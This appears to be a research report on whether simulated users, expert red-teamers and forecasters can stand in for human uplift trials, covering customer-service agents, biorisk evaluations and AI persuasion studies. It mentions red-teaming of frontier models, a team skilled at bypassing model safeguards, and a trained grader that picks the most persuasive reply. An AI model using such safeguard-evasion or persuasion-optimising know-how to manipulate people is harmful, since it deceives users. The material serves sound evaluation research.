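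| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering with one letter | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 points | 40 points |
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

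Before training, using the simulated user was no better overall than giving the model the question and letting it answer freely. The simulated user succeeded far too often because it did not make the mistakes people make. Only 34% of the real conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the person restating the question almost exactly and then submitting the model's answer. Many people asked a related but ambiguous question, for example leaving out a number the model needed. When a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself, GPT-4o had given them the right answer only 36% of the time.

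Simulated patients have a similar fault. *VeriSim* (2026) criticises earlier medical simulations for assuming an "Idealized Patient" who gives an accurate and complete history as soon as they are asked. Tests with such patients would miss much of the fall in accuracy that Raman and colleagues traced to patients' own questions and conversations. To reproduce the rest, a simulator would also have to imitate people's final decisions.

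Training on real conversations clearly helped in *ChatBench*, but a correlation of 0.63 still accounts for only about 40% of the variation between questions. Some of the rest is noise, since the human accuracy for a question could be based on as few as five answers. More importantly, Chang and colleagues trained and tested the simulator with the same two chatbots and the same subjects, so the experiment does not show whether it could predict how people will do with a new model, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

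### Customer-service tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent for an online shop on tasks from τ-Bench. In this benchmark, a customer asks for something such as a return, and the agent has to make the right changes in the shop's database. The customer is normally simulated, but Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the role. GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

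The agent's measured success rate depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake that gap for an improvement in the agent, although only the simulated customer had changed. Results from different testers are therefore hard to compare unless the testers use the same simulator.

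To choose tasks for the human study, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. The gaps within individual levels were larger, averaging 15.1 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall average. For example, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers.

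Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8^5), which would put the task in the lowest level. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using simulated users to rule out a capability, because a developer who had seen only the simulated results might have concluded that the agent could not do these tasks at all.

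The simulated customers also resembled some groups of people more than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in every country.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
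| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success did not differ to a statistically significant degree between countries, but it did between the two American dialects. The gap was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. A simulator checked on one group may therefore mislead testers about another. This matters for uplift because the people developers worry about are not typical users, and testers have few of their real conversations to check a simulator against.

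### Choosing between models

Simulated users did better in a test that needed only an overall ranking. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of a model without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One version was standard, one was given a written description of the person, and two had extra training on people's earlier ratings.

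The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details and what they had written about their values and how AI should behave. In one condition, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

| Who ranked the models | Picked the person's favourite | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
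|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the person's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, from its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| The people themselves | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |

Random guessing would give 25% in every column. The 68.8% is how often people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite, so we shouldn't expect even a very good simulator to reach 100%.

For the group as a whole, the simulated rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The researchers had shuffled the order of the models, so the strong preference for the first-listed model largely averaged out. But with only four models, these correlations are weak evidence about close comparisons. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it put the top two models in the wrong order.

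Real and simulated users had quite different conversations. Simulated users preferred general policy debates, such as remote work, while only real users discussed some topics, such as abortion and recent news. Real users' messages averaged 7.3 on a 10-point scale of how natural they were, while simulated users' messages averaged 2.3. Simulated users also flattered the models far more. Another language model assigned these scores, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

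A simulated user can also change how the tested model behaves. The model tended to become more flattering in its next reply when a real person became more flattering, but it became less flattering when a simulated user did the same. A developer using simulated users to study whether flattery builds up over a long conversation could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

Kirk and colleagues stress that giving GPT-4o a written profile is a common but fairly basic method, and that researchers have since developed better ones. But a more capable model will not necessarily simulate users more realistically, because it may make even fewer of the mistakes that people do.

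### Repeating social-science experiments

The largest comparisons come from social science, where the simulated person usually reads something and answers questions without having a conversation. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments included 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85, and the simulations predicted the real effects at least as well as human forecasters did.

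Cui and colleagues did the same for 156 experiments in psychology and management. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), the simulations reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions. An interaction is a case where one factor changes the effect of another, for example if AI helped beginners more than experts.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews both projects and gives the correlations as roughly 0.85 and 0.5, in an order that would assign 0.85 to Cui and colleagues. But Hewitt and colleagues report 0.85 for their own 70 experiments in their abstract, so the correlation of about 0.5 presumably belongs to Cui and colleagues' 156.

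Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages change people's views by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulated changes are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, but every simulated effect is twice the real one. Hullman and colleagues report that simulations overestimated effects on average in both projects.

Depending on the model, simulations also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where Cui's human participants had shown no significant effect. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 experiments, 20 of which would show a real effect in people. At the highest rates Cui and colleagues found, the simulation would flag about 16 of the 20 real effects and about 66 of the other 80. Only about 20% of the flagged experiments would have a real effect, which is no better than choosing at random. These figures may overstate the problem, because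 some of the original human studies may have been too small to detect effects that exist.

Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which can lead developers to recruit too few people for a trial. Suppose AI raises people's scores on a task by 2 points on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. A trial would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of only 10 points, a developer who relied on them would recruit about 390 people per group, a quarter of the number needed.

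Training on human data may reduce some of these errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. They reported that their best model's predictions became 36% more aligned with people's answers in studies excluded from its training data. Sensitive topics may remain difficult to simulate. For one model that Cui and colleagues tested, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% in studies of topics such as race and gender.

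### Validating first or simulating first

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated participants. In "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that simulated and human results agree in one setting, then rely on simulation alone in a related one. In "simulate-then-validate", they use simulation to decide what to study, then test the most promising ideas on people.

Validating simulated users first saves the most human research, but it depends on their agreement with real users carrying over to new tasks and models. Suppose a developer finds that simulated beginners do about as well as real ones on general biology questions with last year's model. It then uses them to estimate how much a new model helps people plan laboratory work. Both the task and the model have changed, so the earlier agreement is weak evidence that the new estimate is right. Researchers seldom test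 whether agreement carries over. Of 53 studies in a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one compared simulated and human answers to scenarios that were new to the model. Some researchers instead show that readers cannot tell simulated answers from human ones, but answers that sound human can still give a wrong estimate of how many people would succeed.

Simulating first is safer because the final result still comes from people. A team planning an uplift trial could test twenty versions of its instructions on simulated participants, fix the confusing ones, and try the best two on volunteers. Maiorano (2026) proposes something similar for early product design in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*. He compares simulated users' complaints with public reviews and support messages, and does not claim that the simulation matches individual behaviour.

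Simulation is weakest when the effects are small. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments that correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both errors involved smaller effects. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust them.

Simulating first is also no longer safe if a developer skips the human trial whenever the simulation finds no effect.

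### When simulated answers can replace human ones

Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions under which researchers can simply substitute simulated answers for human ones.

The first is no training leakage, meaning the language model has not already seen the scenarios in its training data. A model that has read about a famous experiment may reproduce its result from memory and then fail on a new one. Developers of the largest models, which tend to imitate people best, rarely publish their training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with public training data or experiments that took place after the model's training ended. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a later version of the study by Hewitt and colleagues, notes that many of its experiments were published after GPT-4's training data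 ended. Researchers can also list every scenario they care about and test a random sample of them on people, since the accuracy on that sample applies to the whole list.

The other condition is that replacing people with the simulator must not change the quantity being estimated. For a comparison between groups, this means the simulator's errors must not differ systematically between them. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

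For example, in an invented uplift trial, 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 30 of 100 succeed without it, so U is 1. A simulator correctly predicts the result for 180 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 90%.

| | Real successes | Simulator's mistakes | Simulated successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30 of 100 | Counts 10 failures as successes | 40 of 100 |
| Without AI | 30 of 100 | Counts 10 successes as failures | 20 of 100 |

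The simulated U is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, although AI made no difference. The simulator even gets the total number of successes right, because its errors cancel out across the two groups. In a simple regression, the bias in the estimated effect is:

bias = Cov(Z, ε) ÷ Var(Z)

Here Z is 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it, and ε is the simulated result minus the real one. The average error is +0.1 with AI and −0.1 without it, so the covariance of Z and ε is 0.05. The variance of Z is 0.25, so the bias is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the average error had been the same in both groups, the bias would have been zero.

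Errors of this kind are likely in uplift tests. The untrained simulator in *ChatBench* overestimated how well people do with AI, which would exaggerate uplift if its estimates for people without AI were accurate. But a language model may also be bad at imitating a beginner who knows nothing about biology. If it makes the comparison group too knowledgeable, the test will understate uplift. Without human results, a developer cannot tell which error is larger. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of meeting this condition would no longer need the simulation.

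### Correcting simulated answers with human data

Researchers can use calibration even when the simulator is biased. They collect answers from a small sample of people, have the simulator predict those same people's answers, and use the difference between the two to correct a much larger set of simulated answers.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users would follow a piece of wrong advice. In 10,000 simulated conversations, 60% do. The developer then tests 200 people, of whom 53% follow the advice. The simulator had predicted 61% for those same 200 people, so it overstated the share by 8 points. The corrected estimate is:

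60% − (61% − 53%) = 52%

The 10,000 simulated answers add little uncertainty, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.5 points. The correction is much less certain because it is based on only 200 people. Suppose the simulator was wrong about 48 of them, predicting that 32 would follow the advice when they did not, and that 16 would not when they did. The standard error of the 8-point correction is then about 3.4 points. The combined standard error is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 45% to 59%. The sample of 200 people accounts for about 98% of the variance, so even a million more simulated answers would hardly narrow the interval.

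In this example the correction removes the bias but adds almost no precision, because the 200 people alone would also have given a standard error of about 3.5 points. A method called prediction-powered inference does better by choosing how much weight to give the simulator:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for everyone)

With λ = 1 this is the correction above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator.

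| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people only (λ = 0) | 53% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 52% | 3.5 points | About 210 |
| Best weight (λ ≈ 0.5) | 52.5% | 3.0 points | About 270 |

A more accurate simulator would help more. If it had been wrong about only 20 of the 200 people, with the same 8-point overstatement, the best weight would have made the sample as informative as one of about 560 people.

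Real gains have been smaller so far. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 extra human ones, an increase of about 13%. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys. Human answers are partly unpredictable, which limits how much any simulator can add. A small gain may still be worthwhile when each participant is expensive, as in a laboratory trial.

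The correction is valid only if the 200 people resemble the population that the simulated answers represent. Data from volunteers can correct a simulation of ordinary users, but not one of skilled attackers. The developer also has to measure the simulator's error separately with and without AI, because a difference between the two can create false uplift, as the invented trial showed. A correction based on last year's model may not work for a new one, because people may trust the new model more or ask it different questions. Developers who want to rely on calibrated simulations would therefore need to test at least a few people on each important new model.

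## What expert red-teaming and expert forecasts can show

Simulated users mostly imitate ordinary people, but developers worry most about skilled and determined ones. Specialists can probe a model as such a person might, judge whether its advice would work, and forecast how much it would help others. Red-teamers have found specific strengths and faults that benchmarks miss. But expert forecasters did badly at predicting the results of a large human trial.

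### What specialists add before a trial

An expert can follow up a surprising answer or change the task halfway through, while a benchmark tests only the abilities its designers thought to include. Anthropic reports that red-teamers testing Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the model proposed optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, which suggests that a trial with novices could understate what experts would achieve with it.

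Experts can also tell whether a high-scoring answer would work in practice. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a working design. The grader may reject workable approaches and accept designs that would fail.

Findings from expert red-teaming help researchers choose a trial's tasks and the outcomes to measure. For example, if red-teamers find that a model picks sound methods but gets quantities wrong, researchers can include a harmless task that depends on quantities and record whether participants notice the errors.

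### Expert assessments in 2026 system cards

Anthropic asks its red-teamers to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model. They then rate uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. They rate feasibility separately, from 0 to 3. The table includes figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card.

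| Model | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | At least 12 experts | Rated uplift | Median of 2 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Biology experts | Rated uplift | Median of 2 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 chemistry experts | Rated uplift | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert (3 on the scale), one gave it 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists with doctorates, paired with AI specialists | Planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |

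A rating of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The red-teamers' ratings suggest that Mythos 5.1 is a good assistant. Its benchmark score alone might suggest that it could replace a virologist, since it scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for the average expert. The two results are compatible because the benchmark consists of separate questions, while the red-teamers had to develop a whole plan. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

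In the crop exercise, the best team of generalists outscored a specialist team on every measure. The specialists still had a small advantage in noticing technical problems, including a conflict between parts of a design that the model had not pointed out. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how far apart the teams would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model, but nobody tested this.

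### Why a few experts' ratings are weak evidence

Anthropic's uplift scale uses web search as its baseline, but red-teaming exercises usually have no group that works with web search alone, so each expert has to imagine the comparison. An expert may overestimate what a beginner could find online, or underestimate how much a clear explanation would help, so an uplift rating of 2 does not mean a U of 2.

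Anthropic's red-teamers rate the plans that result from their tests, whereas some others stop once harmful content appears. But nobody can check these ratings by carrying out a harmful plan. Vaccaro and colleagues add that developers often publish only summaries too brief for anyone to repeat the work. They also criticise a simpler assessment, in which Google asked specialists to judge Gemini's answers to 50 adversarial questions. The specialists could say whether the answers were accurate, but not what a user would have achieved with them.

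The result also depends on which experts take part and how many. Suppose each expert has an independent 10% chance of discovering a particular dangerous ability. The chance that at least one expert finds it is 27% with three experts and 65% with ten, so a failure by all ten to find it gives only limited reassurance. One unusual opinion can also skew a small panel's result. If the three chemistry ratings were 3, 3 and 0, the median would be 3 but the mean would be 2.

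MCNAIR agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It objects that this conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of experts who may number fewer than ten, and that Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. Relying on so few experts becomes a bigger problem as models approach the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic called its decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than its decisions about earlier models.

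### RAND's 2024 study

The early exercises had the same weakness. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one from 2023 in which three groups of three or four students used language models to explore planning a biological attack. No group worked without a model, so the exercise could not show what the models added.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) added the missing comparison with teams that had only the internet. The study, for the American research organisation RAND, used two unnamed models from summer 2023. It formed 15 teams and used 12 in the main comparison. Each team of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours' work per person, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of the models.

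Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9. They scored alone, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 on one measure and 1 on the other gets a viability score of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5. The lower figure makes sense because an attack fails if either part of the plan fails.

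| Access | Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 |

The plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). None of the plans was satisfactory. The teams' individual scores give a 95% interval for the models' effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study is evidence against a large benefit but not a small one. RAND would have needed about 13 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain.

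Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a model. A third, skilled at getting around models' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. Chat records and interviews showed that this score came mainly from careful reading of published research. It may be too high, because only four specialists rated the plan and they skipped the second round of scoring, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

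The records also suggested why the models had not helped. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to web searches. Model B answered more readily, but users had to spend time checking its answers. One team said model B had given them the information they needed, yet their plan scored lowest of the 12. This is a reason to be cautious about exercises that ask participants how much a model helped, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2.

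Model A refused often, so RAND measured the models together with their safeguards, and an attacker who removed the safeguards might have done better. In its later 2024 trial, OpenAI tested people individually and gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Anthropic later removed the safeguards from much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work instead of written plans. RAND's result is now mainly of historical interest.

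### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Expert judgement is itself a surrogate, because it relies on opinions about how people would perform instead of measuring their performance. Researchers can test it by asking experts to predict a trial's results. While Hong and colleagues' trial was running and its results were still unknown, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks.

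| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The last column is the difference between the two medians, so it only approximates the gain a typical forecaster expected.

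Chance could explain why the overall median forecast for the comparison group, 12%, was too high. Five of the 76 people in that group succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Chance cannot easily explain the error for the AI group, where the plausible range is about 2% to 13% and even the superforecasters' median was higher. A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been closer to the measured gain than any of these medians.

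The virologists made the largest errors in predicting success rates, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard laboratory work is for beginners. But the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and this was only one trial. Always predicting no difference would have been wrong for Zhang and colleagues' trial, where AI greatly raised novices' test scores. Researchers would need forecasts of many trials to learn which forecasters to trust on which kinds of task.

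Errors like these can lead researchers to plan a trial that is too small. A trial based on the median forecasts of 12% and 27% would need about 105 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At the comparison group's actual rate of 6.6%, it would need about 320 per group for the same chance of detecting even a doubling. A small pilot would probably be a better guide to a task's difficulty than experts' estimates.

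Forecasts are still worth collecting before a trial, as METR proposes, because they help show whether people learned anything from the trial. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

The forecasters also predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters agreed surprisingly closely, given that the 2025 success rate was so uncertain and that the 2026 models no longer make many of the older models' mistakes.

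### The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk

In an earlier study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the models themselves. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

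Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants in this study underestimated how soon models would do well on a benchmark, while forecasters in the later study overestimated how much such models would help novices. A developer therefore cannot correct for both errors by adjusting all expert forecasts in the same direction.

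The later forecasts also cast some doubt on the 1.5% estimate. By then o3 had matched the virologists, but the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that experts' predictions of what they would believe after a benchmark result are a poor basis for a fixed safety threshold.

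The median expert also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median forecast of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if, in addition, models' safeguards were harder to get around and synthetic DNA orders had to be screened.

Estimates of such rare events are hard to check. Ten years without an epidemic would be 97% likely if the annual risk were 0.3%, and still 86% likely if it were 1.5%. Predictions of trial results are a better test of expert judgement because researchers can check them within months.

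Some risk modellers already use expert estimates in place of missing trials. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how models at different levels of capability would change each part of a risk scenario. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. The method also tries language models in the role of experts. It makes the assumptions explicit, but the ranges show only how uncertain the experts feel, and the experts may all share the same error. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate uplift for a step in a cyberattack. Some workshop participants also worried that nobody had properly validated simulated experts.

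### Where red-teaming belongs

Specialists are useful before a benchmark exists because they know which practical problems cause people to fail. For example, AI Frontiers reports that 57 virologists helped develop the questions for the Virology Capabilities Test.

The main round of red-teaming belongs between the benchmarks and the trial. A high benchmark score shows that a model might help people, and red-teamers can look for the points where its advice would fail or make the most difference. Researchers can then build the trial around those points. If the experts find a serious danger, the developer should strengthen safeguards without waiting for the trial. If they find nothing, the trial should still go ahead, because a small panel can miss something the model can do and experts have not shown that they can predict what other people will achieve.

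After a trial, specialists can help explain a null result by reading the chat records and notebooks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for the laboratory trial. Specialists who know which participants failed may find a cause of failure in every record, so researchers should hide the outcomes until the specialists have marked the bad advice.

If a developer can run only one round of red-teaming on a leading model, it should usually do so before the human trial. The model will probably score high on the existing benchmarks anyway, and a trial of the wrong task could waste months of participants' work.

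## Whether persuasion can be measured without people

The argument that surrogates save time and money is weaker for persuasion, because a persuasion trial on the wrong topic may waste only a week, while a laboratory trial of the wrong task can waste months. Persuasion is also, by definition, a change in a person, so a test without people can measure only things that might accompany that change. Testers have had models grade arguments or play the person being persuaded, and have counted how often a system tries to persuade or manipulate. A simple count of factual claims has predicted changes in opinion well, but nobody has yet shown that any of these methods predicts what people do.

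### How quickly a persuasion trial can run

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, describe two experiments with British adults recruited online. They collected data from 8,000 participants in six days in September 2025, and from another 9,950 in 13 days the following March. Participants earned about £12 an hour, and the conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, by contrast, took eight weeks and had 153 participants.

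At that pace, a developer could compare two models before a release. Suppose people's final opinions, after allowing for their starting opinions, have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers would need about 510 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference between two models, and at the September rate they could recruit them in less than a day. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 6,300 people per group, or roughly nine days of recruitment.

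Trials that compare AI with skilled human debaters are slower, because the debaters have to be online at the same time as the participants. But a developer does not need debaters to test whether its new model is more persuasive than its old one.

### The human trials that set the standard

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

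Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, so a test of single messages would understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month later. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than other strategies, such as storytelling. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

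Among leading models, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. For models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.8 points. Among models that companies trained with their own methods, computation had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Developers therefore cannot assume that an updated model is no more persuasive just because it is no larger.

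Hackenburg and colleagues then compared newer models with skilled people in a preprint first released in June 2026. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows the effects on political opinions, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
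| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

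Most of the effect faded within five to ten months of the conversations. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A surrogate that accurately predicted opinions at the end of a chat would therefore still be a poor guide to opinions months later.

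Participants in these trials were paid to take part, and the human persuaders were strangers to them. People may be harder to engage in ordinary life, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every day may be easier to influence. Neither study tested repeated conversations over months.

### Models that grade arguments

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early attempt to compare automated and human results. The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated their support again. The 56 claims covered less polarised subjects, such as rules for space exploration. Arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, were about as persuasive as those written by people without special training.

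Anthropic also tried to replace the human readers with models, but the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". It suggested that this may be because models favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the human scores. Only three people rated each argument, and different people find different arguments convincing. If two people's ratings of the arguments have a correlation of 0.1, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 3 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.25, and even a perfect grader could reach a correlation of only √0.25 = 0.5 with that average. Anthropic did not report the correlation it found, so its result is weak evidence about how well models could grade arguments, even for the models of 2024.

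*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) found that models matched people at telling strong arguments from weak ones and at judging whether an argument would appeal to a person with certain traits. Combined predictions from several models were better than people's. However, people may not be very good at these tasks, and recognising the stronger of two arguments is different from estimating how far either would change someone's opinion.

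Training a grader on human results seems to help. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, a persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the grader picked the one it expected to work best. In tests with new participants, this method made two open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. For proprietary models, it made no difference in one experiment and added 0.8 points in another.

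This is good evidence that a grader trained on human data can choose between messages from the same model. The researchers never used the grader to predict a new model's total effect, so the result doesn't show that it could. Someone could also misuse the grader to pick the most persuasive reply and send it.

### Models that play the target

Another method is to give a model an opinion, have a second model argue with it, and measure how much the opinion changes. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), used this method to rank nine small models as "convincers" and "skeptics". Roy considered human skeptics ideal but used models because of limited time and resources, assuming that models trained on human writing would hold roughly human beliefs. The ranking shows which models changed other models' answers most, but not whether people would respond the same way.

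Roy's measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, captures how much two sets of probabilities differ but not the direction of the change. If a skeptic gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and later gives it 70%, the divergence is about 0.03 bits. It is the same if the skeptic drops to 30%. On this measure alone, an argument that backfired would look as persuasive as one that worked, so testers also need to record the direction of each change.

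*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated targets with people, matching each simulation to a human participant. The simulated changes in belief differed significantly from the human ones unless the models started from realistic opinions, and they became steadily less accurate as the starting opinions moved away from a human's. Adding demographic details and personality traits, a common way to make simulated people more realistic, did not significantly improve accuracy. Results also varied between models, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that a simulation is accurate.

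Starting opinions matter for real people too. In the trials against debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 points among those with relatively high agreement. A simulated voter who starts out too sympathetic has less room to move, so a test could underestimate how persuasive a model is. Developers could fix this cheaply by surveying people's opinions first and giving each simulated voter one of their answers.

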